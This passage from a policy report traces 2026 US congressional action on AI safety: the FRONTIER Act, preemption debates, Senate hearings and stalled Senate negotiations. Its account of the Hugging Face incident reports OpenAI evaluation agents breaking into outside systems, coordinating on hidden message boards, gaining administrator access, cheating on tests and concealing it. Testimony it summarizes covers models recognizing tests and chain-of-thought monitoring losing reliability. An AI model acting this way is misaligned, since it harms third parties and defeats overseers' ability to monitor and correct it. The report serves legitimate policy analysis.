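Trahan told critics of preemption that the draft left states in charge where AI affects people, such as in hiring, housing and health care. She admitted that it is hard to draw a clear legal line between developing a model and using it, and promised to fix any wording that threatened consumer protection. She also cited the draft's expiry date, which would force Congress to return to the subject in about three years. The expiry date is a reasonable safeguard against bad drafting, but it would also let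 good safety rules lapse if Congress did nothing.

Labor and consumer groups, including the AFL-CIO (the main federation of American unions), Public Citizen and Public Knowledge, also criticized the preemption. Trahan answered the unions by pointing to provisions in the draft that would require employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff and the Labor Department to study how AI affected jobs. She argued that Congress needs this data before it can reform taxes or unemployment support. That explains why the draft offers workers mostly information, but it is not a response to the unions' objection to limiting state laws.

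Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the text within hours. The leaders of a House commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, who had led the 2024 House task force with Obernolte, said it could not serve "as the basis for productive dialogue".

The White House was also skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Two industry trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, but Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from other industry groups. Opponents of regulation could fairly object that the draft let an agency write many of the rules later, so companies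 could not know what they were agreeing to. The sponsors' main reply was that only a handful of very large companies would face the heavier duties.

### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

On July 23 the same six members introduced a much shorter bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the draft's rules for frontier models, with many changes, and drops the sections on jobs, education and research. The table compares both versions with the 2025 moratorium.

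| | Moratorium (2025) | Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Most laws aimed at AI | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | Laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
| Duration | Ten years, later five | Three years | No end date |
| Federal safety duties | None | Risk plans, model reports, incident reports, audits | The same, plus registration |
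| Who needs a licensed auditor | Nobody | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Time to report an incident | No duty | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to suspend a dangerous model | None | None | Commerce secretary, by emergency order |
| Agency in charge | None | CAISI, with up to $100 million a year | A new under secretary of commerce, with no set budget |
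| Whistleblower protection | None | For reports of federal violations | None |

The preemption became much narrower. California could apparently keep its rules on training data and labeling, because they do not concern catastrophic risk. States could also still pass laws to protect children from AI and to govern their own use of it, two of the exceptions in Trump's December order. Bullock had suggested almost exactly this trade, in which Congress would replace state laws on catastrophic risk with federal rules and leave other state laws alone.

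But the limits on states no longer expire, though Trahan had called the three-year expiry critical only weeks earlier. The federal duties have also become permanent.

The federal duties still apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the limits on state law apply to AI models of any size. By the earlier estimate, the base model of DeepSeek's R1 needed about a thirtieth of that computation. If an American company built a similar model, the act would not require the company to disclose the risks, and would stop states from requiring disclosure. This gap would probably grow as training methods improve, because the under secretary may raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

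The preemption clause bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations on developers in these areas, and the word "new" could cause years of litigation. It might mean any obligation beyond the federal ones, or only those that states add after the act passes. On the second reading, California's and New York's safety laws would survive.

### Power to stop a model

The largest addition came after a confrontation between the government and Anthropic. On June 12, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, because of concerns about its hacking abilities. Bullock wrote that this in effect forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. He argued that, whether or not the danger was real, the government had improvised with powers Congress never designed for AI and had denied the company due process.

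The FRONTIER Act would create a procedure for such cases. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model, including its development and internal use, if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days. The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold one and decide. A final order could then last 90 days and be renewed, but each renewal would need a new finding of danger. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

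No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The act therefore gives the government more power to stop a dangerous model than Hawley and Blumenthal proposed, and protects companies from improvised bans. It does not require government testing before release, the main purpose of the senators' bill.

Companies have reason to worry about how this would work. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which could describe almost any catastrophic risk from a model already in use. A company could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until the secretary issued a final one, and it could lose a leading product for forty-five days.

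Safety advocates worry instead that the secretary would never use the power. Bullock noted that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. A licensed auditor who found an imminent danger would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would not have to act.

### Why safety groups still wanted changes

Americans for Responsible Innovation concludes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) that the bill fixes some of the earlier draft's faults but still needs critical changes. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for companies' safety plans, so a vague plan like xAI's might no longer be enough. A company would also have to tell its auditor within 14 days how it intended to correct any problems. However, the act sets no specific penalty for ignoring the auditor's advice,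 and it drops whistleblower protection.

It also authorizes no new money, apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers. The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules for safety plans and auditors, then would have to license those auditors and review every incident report from developers. Lack of money was also a serious weakness of Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. It is more serious here because the lasting ban on state rules would keep states from stepping in if the federal office did its work badly.

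The sponsors presented the bill as a response to events. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, who said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill would probably have required the developer to report the incident as a loss of control. But the reports would be confidential. State attorneys general could read them, while Congress would get only a yearly summary that did not identify the companies.

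Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and said the bill was imperfect but Congress needed something that could pass. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said advice from researchers and civil society had improved the bill, and the much narrower preemption supports his claim.

### What changed in the bargain

In 2025 Obernolte defended banning state AI laws without setting any federal safety rules. By July 2026 he was sponsoring legislation that would require audits and incident reports, let the federal government shut down a model, and preempt only state rules on the same subjects.

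Mythos helped persuade Trahan to negotiate, but Obernolte would have moved toward a deal anyway because of the vote count in the Senate. Preemption without safety rules had failed in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority, and any ordinary bill would need Democratic votes.

The states also improved their bargaining position by passing laws. Bullock found that parts of the June draft copied California's transparency law almost word for word. California could not have enforced that law if the moratorium had survived in July 2025 and the state had accepted its terms. The moratorium's opponents were mostly concerned about children and artists, but defeating it also left California free to enforce the law that became a model for a federal safety bill.

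The new bargain cannot be attributed to Congress as a whole. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that neither Obernolte nor Trahan had a leadership role on the Energy and Commerce Committee, the main committee responsible for the bill, and neither appeared to have the backing of their party's leaders. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to that committee, which Guthrie chaired, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan.

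## Hearings in 2026 and the return of safety witnesses

Several hearings on AI in the first half of 2026 resembled those held a year earlier. Committees asked how AI could raise productivity and keep the United States ahead of China, and heard little about severe harm. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into another company's computers. By the end of September, Senator Josh Hawley was chairing a hearing on AI that acts against its makers' instructions.

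### Productivity, finance and cyberattacks

On March 3, a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". "Safety" here referred to improvements that AI might bring to hospitals and factories. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* reports that the chairman, Ted Budd of North Carolina, opened by warning that China was well placed to spread AI quickly.

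Three of the four witnesses came from companies. Demetri Giannikopoulos of Rad AI said that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 800,000 Americans a year, and that AI would help physicians rather than replace them. Brittany Ng of Siemens reported that industrial AI had halved machine downtime, and asked lawmakers to treat it differently from consumer AI. Damion Shelton, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, warned that Chinese humanoid robots had security flaws and sent data to remote servers. Budd asked all the witnesses whether they would benefit from government data that AI could easily use.

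The fourth witness, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, came closest to criticizing the government. But he complained that it had missed its 2019 goal of doubling funding for AI research, not that it was doing too little about AI's dangers.

The Senate Banking Committee's hearing on June 11 had an even more optimistic title, "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance". Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, dissented, telling the senators that the AI industry endangered the economy and the public whether or not it was a financial bubble. Her colleague Amba Kak had defended state AI laws in the House a year before. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had been warning about the financing of data centers since January. Legis1 reported that she and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill around the time of the hearing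 requiring a federal office to collect data on financial companies' exposure to AI. A crash could do great damage, but its cause would be the money invested in AI rather than anything an AI system did, so this was not safety testimony in the sense of 2023.

A House Homeland Security subcommittee came closer on June 4, with a hearing on frontier models and cybersecurity. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the witnesses as Sandra Joyce of Google, Jack Cable of the security company Corridor, the policy analyst Matthew Guariglia, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, they said AI could strengthen the country's defenses but had also made sophisticated attacks easier, and they worried about Chinese efforts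 to copy American models. These issues were all already on the administration's agenda.

No scientists discussed human extinction at the committee hearings, but four did at a public panel held on April 29 by Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats. They were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), David Krueger, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, all four thought that prominent warnings were not overstated, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Sanders complained that the Senate had had "no serious discussion" of the threat. He overlooked the hearings of 2023 and 2024, but his complaint was a reasonable description of the Senate's main AI hearings since then.

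### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents gained access to its systems without permission while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability.

The most detailed figures Congress heard came from Chris Painter, president of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models and investigated the incident. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had also found ways to cheat on their tests, then spent days trying to hide it. Painter called the attack an "offshoot" of this larger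 effort.

The message board seems to have mattered. If all 700 attackers came from it, more than half of its agents took part, compared with 7% of the agents in the evaluation. The agents may have drawn one another in, or those most inclined to cheat may have been the ones that joined the board. If they drew one another in, a test that examines one agent at a time could miss the danger completely.

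A year earlier, Jack Clark had assured the House China committee that nobody had seen a model behave in the real world like the one that resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's fictional test scenario. The OpenAI agents were also in a test, but they attacked a real company. Their attempts to conceal what they had done would fit the definition of scheming in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. Erin Houchin was probably referring to this incident when she helped introduce the FRONTIER Act that month.

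More came out over the next two months. On September 4, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had broken into a German website in May and used it to leave each other messages. OpenAI officials had known about the break-in for weeks without disclosing it. Within days, six research groups said the agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026).

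Hawley then opened an inquiry into how OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face breach. In a letter to Sam Altman, quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026), he alleged that OpenAI knew by May that its agents were using unsanctioned message boards, and that in late June the agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own systems. In early July, he alleged, OpenAI's leaders rebuilt a compromised server and approved restarting the evaluations "without understanding what the agents were doing". He called this reckless. If the allegations are right, the company's managers carried on despite clear warnings. That is a more ordinary failure than a machine outwitting its makers, and rules could more easily prevent it.

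### A resignation and a private briefing

Congress was slow to react in public. Irwin noted that the Senate was in recess until September 14. Some members wrote letters in the meantime. On August 10, Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg that new stories about their companies losing control of AI were appearing almost every day.

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI making models more capable through pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left because he thought neither company took the dangers seriously, and that he suggested a pause in AI development as a possible solution. His post on X had more than 100 million views within days. Dan Selsam, who worked on capabilities at OpenAI, also published a warning around this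 time. He wrote that he barely looked at raw code anymore and that researchers increasingly depended on the models "even to perceive the world".

Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) covered criticism of Congress for ignoring such warnings. METR published its investigation on August 26, Reuters reported the German break-in nine days later, and Coxon's post followed within days, so nobody can say which of them led three senators with opposing views on AI to work on the same bill. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with bringing them together, something a decade of hearings had not managed, but that gives one post too much credit. Coxon had an audience that no hearing has ever had, but he was not under oath and senators could not question him. By September 11, senators from both parties were separately demanding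 information from OpenAI about the breach, not about Coxon, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

Sanders cited Coxon's post when he invited senators to a private briefing on September 16. His three speakers were Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Stan noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Chuck Schumer's 2023 forums for senators were also private, but the guests included Altman and other company heads.

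The briefing went ahead, and Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, reported that Hinton attended and warned as he left that perhaps one year remained to set limits on AI. Tegmark spoke to Fox News Digital afterward about a bipartisan briefing and said lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously. He wanted an "FDA for AI", according to Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*. Gary Marcus had proposed much the same thing to the Senate in May 2023, but in a public hearing.

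A private briefing leaves no public record, so senators cannot later hold a speaker to what was said, and the public must rely on what participants choose to repeat. Privacy also lets a senator ask a basic question or admit to being worried without seeing it on the news. Hinton's remarks to reporters do not establish what he told the senators or whether he persuaded any of them.

### "Rogue AI"

Two weeks later, Hawley held a public hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". He did it in the Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, which he chaired. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) and Roll Call together give five witnesses:

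- Chris Painter, president of METR
- Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at Dragos, which protects industrial computer systems
- Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director of the AI Futures Project and a former OpenAI researcher

In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) stressed that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, worried that they lacked those facts because companies might never report many incidents.

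Hobbhahn argued that AI is becoming more capable faster than researchers are learning to control it. As evidence, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites a task in which Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. The paper also cites Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These numbers show that capabilities are growing quickly, but they don't measure control, so Hobbhahn needs other evidence that control is falling behind.

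Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hobbhahn how far off AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly read. Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in a non-English form that they did not fully understand. This matters because developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Hobbhahn said another model could be trained to translate, but called this "a very brittle solution". He asked Congress to require outside evaluators to work inside AI companies while models are in development and internal use, and to preserve people's ability to read the models' reasoning.

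His request fits the July incident better than some older proposals do. At the hearing, Blumenthal promoted the testing bill he had sponsored with Hawley, but the bill does not cover internal use, and the Hugging Face attack started in OpenAI's own evaluation.

### Kokotajlo's forecast

Kokotajlo told the senators he had left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing toward superintelligence and plan to reach it by having AI systems do the research. AI already writes almost all the code at such companies. He gave a roughly 50% chance that they would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028.

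If they succeed, he said, they will have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, which he estimated at about a thousand agents. People now manage AI systems like employees. After automation, they would be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, and would depend on AI-written explanations to know what was going on. The systems would also design their successors, so a hidden fault in one generation could carry over into the next.

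He gave three reasons why such faults would become harder to find. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Their written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. They are also getting so good at hacking that they might destroy the evidence of what they had done. He added that the agents in the July incident had apparently gone through some alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, and had scored reasonably well on alignment tests. These points weaken the case for relying on tests before release, a central request of safety witnesses since Altman in 2023. Tests are still useful for finding out whether a model can help make a weapon, but less so for finding out whether it will deceive its testers.

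A 50% forecast is hard to prove wrong because either outcome is compatible with it. Hobbhahn also thought leading labs could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years, but agreement between two people who study the same risks is limited evidence. The forecast was useful to Congress mainly because it set a timescale. If there is even a 20% chance of automated research by 2028, a law that takes three years to pass will probably come too late to shape how companies automate research.

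Kokotajlo wanted much more transparency. He said OpenAI had allowed METR to investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on site. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

His other proposal went further than anything Hobbhahn asked for. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%. The companies could use the freed computing power to serve customers, lower prices or study safety. He wanted the government to intervene because Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" but had not yet done so.

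A limit set as a percentage would weaken as a company's computing power grew. Under a 10% limit, a company that expanded its total computing power fivefold could use the equivalent of half its original total for research. If its computing power doubled every year, that would take a little over two years. An absolute limit would avoid this problem, but officials would still have to decide what counts as research when the same machines serve customers in the morning and run experiments at night. Kokotajlo proposed judging any such policy by whether progress toward automated research slowed down.

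### Who pays for the damage?

Hawley was more interested in liability. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. He argued that AI agents are products and that people who make them recklessly should be liable if the agents shut down a bank or a hospital emergency room.

Ohm thought courts could already do some of this. The victim of an AI agent could sue in a state court for negligence or over a defective product, and federal and state authorities could act against unfair or deceptive business practices. He said common law had adapted to new technology for centuries, but he told Liu that applying it to AI agents would produce "a lot of confusing case law" and that a clear statute would be better. Criminal law is harder to use because hacking offenses can require proof of intent, which legislators wrote into the law with human offenders in mind. An agent may have no intent that a court would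 recognize, and its developer may not have intended the attack.

Ohm therefore recommended strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Victims would have to prove only that the agent caused the harm, not that the developer was careless. Suppose an agent escapes from a company's test and disables a power station. Under negligence law, the company could defend itself by showing that its precautions were reasonable, but under strict liability it would still have to pay.

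Hawley's slogan describes strict liability, but the bill he had announced the day before would make AI companies liable for reckless design, which is harder to prove than negligence. The allegations in his letter to Altman might meet that standard. Ohm's rule would probably not cover the Hugging Face breach, because nobody was physically hurt and a site for sharing AI models is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. On the day Hawley announced his bill, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the breach under California's computer-access law. The group asked for a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, not for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

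Gaudette focused on human attackers. He said AI was making existing methods of attacking industrial systems faster and easier to use, though not necessarily creating new ones. An attacker had used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He said many small American utilities lacked the staff and money to monitor their networks well. Funding utilities may do more good against this kind of threat than regulating AI developers, though it would not help against systems as capable as the ones Kokotajlo expected.

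### An empty chair and the question of China

Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had received the invitation only the Friday before, but had held dozens of meetings about AI safety with members of both parties in recent weeks. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but Altman's absence was conspicuous. The hearing was about his own company's agents, and he had asked the Senate to regulate his industry in 2023 and returned in 2025 to ask for infrastructure. The meetings were no substitute for testimony, because the public could not hear what OpenAI asked for in them.

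The senators disagreed about whether stricter rules would let China catch up, though not entirely along party lines. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, said several times that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but warned, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared some of her concern and felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego doubted the premise and asked why the Chinese government, which strictly controls the internet, would let rogue AI agents "go crazy" in its economy.

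Gallego's argument is sound but incomplete. The Chinese government has strong reasons not to tolerate systems it cannot control, but it could restrict how people use AI agents while racing to build better ones, and it might overestimate its control of them, as OpenAI apparently did. Ernst's objection applies to Coxon's suggestion of a pause, and partly to Kokotajlo's limit on research, which is meant to slow American companies down. It is a weak objection to incident reporting or Ohm's liability rule. Ashley Moody, another Florida Republican, asked the witnesses about transparency and incident reporting, so there was room for agreement even among senators who rejected a pause.

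Hawley remained unusual in his party. The White House was relying on safety commitments that AI executives had signed the previous day and that President Trump called "morally binding". Kim wanted more than voluntary commitments, to make sure they were not "just empty declarations".

### Did the academics come back?

The closest comparison is July 2023, when Amodei, Bengio and Russell gave the most detailed safety testimony of Blumenthal's series of hearings. The table counts each witness once, by the background most relevant to their testimony.

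| Main background | July 25, 2023 | September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| University scientist | 2 (Bengio, Russell) | 0 |
| Head of an AI developer | 1 (Amodei) | 0 |
| Former staff of an AI developer | 0 | 1 (Kokotajlo) |
| Independent AI research group | 0 | 2 (Painter, Hobbhahn) |
| Law professor | 0 | 1 (Ohm) |
| Cybersecurity company | 0 | 1 (Gaudette) |

The Senate was hearing safety testimony again, but not from university scientists. Ohm, the only academic, testified about the law. Kokotajlo could also count as a nonprofit researcher, which would bring that group to three of the five witnesses. The AI Index would probably classify the panel as one academic, one person from industry and three "others", which would not show how much of the testimony was about severe harm.

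Two hearings are too few to establish a trend, and Hawley may have chosen these witnesses only because they knew about the July incident. But the shift away from professors and company heads was already visible in September 2024, when Helen Toner and William Saunders testified as former OpenAI insiders. A Democrat chaired that hearing, so the 2025 turn to deregulation cannot fully explain the shift.

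A change in the evidence probably matters more. In 2023 the main question was whether people might lose control of AI, and Bengio and Russell were as qualified as anyone to answer it. By 2026 senators wanted to know what thousands of agents had done on a company's servers. Painter's group had investigated that, and a professor without access to OpenAI's records could not have described it.

Relying on evaluators has drawbacks. METR depends on AI companies for access, and groups like METR and Apollo would have more work if Congress required the outside evaluations that Hobbhahn recommended. That doesn't make their evidence wrong, and Painter's account was unflattering to OpenAI. But Bengio and Russell depended much less on the companies and could speak freely without risking their next investigation.

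Scientists reached senators in 2026 through Sanders. He was in the minority and did not chair a committee, so he held a panel and a private briefing instead of a hearing. Hinton, a University of Toronto emeritus professor who had worked at Google for years, privately warned senators about AI and was the best-known scientist to warn them that year.

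## The contest over binding safety rules, September to December 2026

While Josh Hawley was investigating OpenAI in September 2026, three other senators were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government stop an AI company from releasing a dangerous model. They were John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee would have to approve the bill; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cruz had led the attempt to freeze state AI laws in 2025, and he still wanted to override some of them.

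### What the three senators were negotiating

Thune and Klobuchar had got a bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee in the 118th Congress, and aides told Roll Call that the new bill built on it (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Cruz had scheduled a markup before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. The reports about OpenAI's agents and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic followed. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week.

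The Senate negotiators had not published a text, so the public knew about the bill only through Senate aides and lobbyists. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported for Reuters that the bill would put a duty of care on the developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". A later Reuters story, carried by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products.

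If the government judged a model unsafe, it could block the release, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. A mistaken order could cost the company months of sales if it has to wait for the court's ruling before releasing the model. If it can release the model in the meantime, the model could cause harm before the government wins the case, and a company cannot take back model weights it has published.

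The duty of care raises a similar problem, because Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". With a flexible standard, Congress would not have to guess which tests will matter in three years, and a company could not defend itself by showing it had passed an outdated one. But courts often judge what is reasonable partly by what others in an industry do. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and Marius Hobbhahn told the Senate that same month that control methods were falling behind. If all of those companies take poor precautions, a court might consider those precautions reasonable.

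That would explain who supported the bill. OpenAI was its strongest supporter among the companies, while Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups feared it would let the industry police itself, according to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. Although the bill included a power to block models, safety advocates had reason to doubt that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would use it, as with the FRONTIER Act.

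The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. This would have most affected California, New York and Illinois, whose frontier AI laws are the subject of AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Who would run the tests?

The hardest disagreement was over testing. Klobuchar said developers should have to work with government experts "to verify and test models". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, went further, calling for scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and biological or nuclear weapons. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had also chosen the Energy Department, which runs those laboratories, for their testing bill.

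The draft that Reuters described would have allowed the commerce secretary to send testers. That is much weaker than requiring a test of every advanced model, because a secretary who doubts the danger could choose not to send them. But a mandate would have required enough skilled government testers to keep up with every company's models. CAISI's budget was small, so a mandate without new money could have left companies waiting a long time for tests.

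Cruz described his aim narrowly, as legislation on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". He did not mention loss of control, although OpenAI's runaway agents had alarmed his colleagues. A bill limited to those threats would have been simpler to implement, but it might not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face.

### Why the talks stalled

Cantwell posted her objections on X on September 9. She opposed a light-touch approach, and she opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Within two days, Gold (2026) predicted in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the bill would face difficulties. Cantwell was not one of the negotiators, but she had given them feedback. The bill would need Democratic votes, and Klobuchar would struggle to win over other Democrats while Cantwell, the party's senior member on the committee, opposed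 the deal.

Republicans were also divided. Thune told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without hurting the country's position in the AI race. His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, saw no solution that was "going to have a vote". Several senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their party's policy lunch on September 15. President Trump had said existing law already gave the government adequate tools. Republicans who voted for the bill would therefore have been taking a risk for a measure he seemed unlikely to sign.

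Congress also had little time to act before the elections on November 3, with the House planning to meet for only one week and the Senate for three. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. By September 16, the window for action before the elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

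On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed that their committee would not act before the elections. Cruz said that without a bipartisan agreement, any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the elections and the new Congress in January, and added, "I'm frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Cruz gave the most convincing explanation of why the senators could not introduce a bill. They had agreed that the government should be able to act against a catastrophic risk, but had not agreed on who would look for one or what the states would give up in return. The short calendar explains only why Congress could not pass a law before November.

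### Demands from outside the talks

Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, their year-old bill to require testing by the Energy Department. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter that Solender obtained. They argued that swarms of rogue agents had removed any doubt about the damage such systems could do. The letter was awkward for Thune, who could schedule floor votes but was negotiating a different bill.

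Hawley presented the request as modest, saying that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". He had a point about the lack of process. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House had set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In August, Mark Warner of Virginia and four other Senate Democrats had complained that the review's standards were opaque and that responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI were haphazard (Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A company facing an unpredictable review might prefer a compulsory one with clear rules.

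The safety groups made their own demands on September 16, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders from 20 organizations and five individuals. The signatories wanted the government, not the companies, to set mandatory safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits, including of unreleased models, and a federal law that let states go further. They described these demands as the minimum they would expect from any federal framework.

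The unusual mix of signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which work on catastrophic risk, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Daniel Kokotajlo signed two weeks before he testified to Hawley's subcommittee. The signatories told the Senate that advanced AI posed "plausibly existential risks to humanity", whereas the coalition that defeated the moratorium in 2025 had talked mostly about children and artists.

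None of the leading bills met all of the groups' demands. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require testing but set no safety standards, and both the FRONTIER Act in the House and the Senate negotiators' draft would override state laws. A letter whose minimum demands exceed every leading proposal can give a negotiator like Cantwell more leverage, but it also makes a compromise harder to defend.

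Other members went further. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, were promoting a House bill to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. On September 23, Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" on AI regulation, even within their own parties.

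### The case against binding rules

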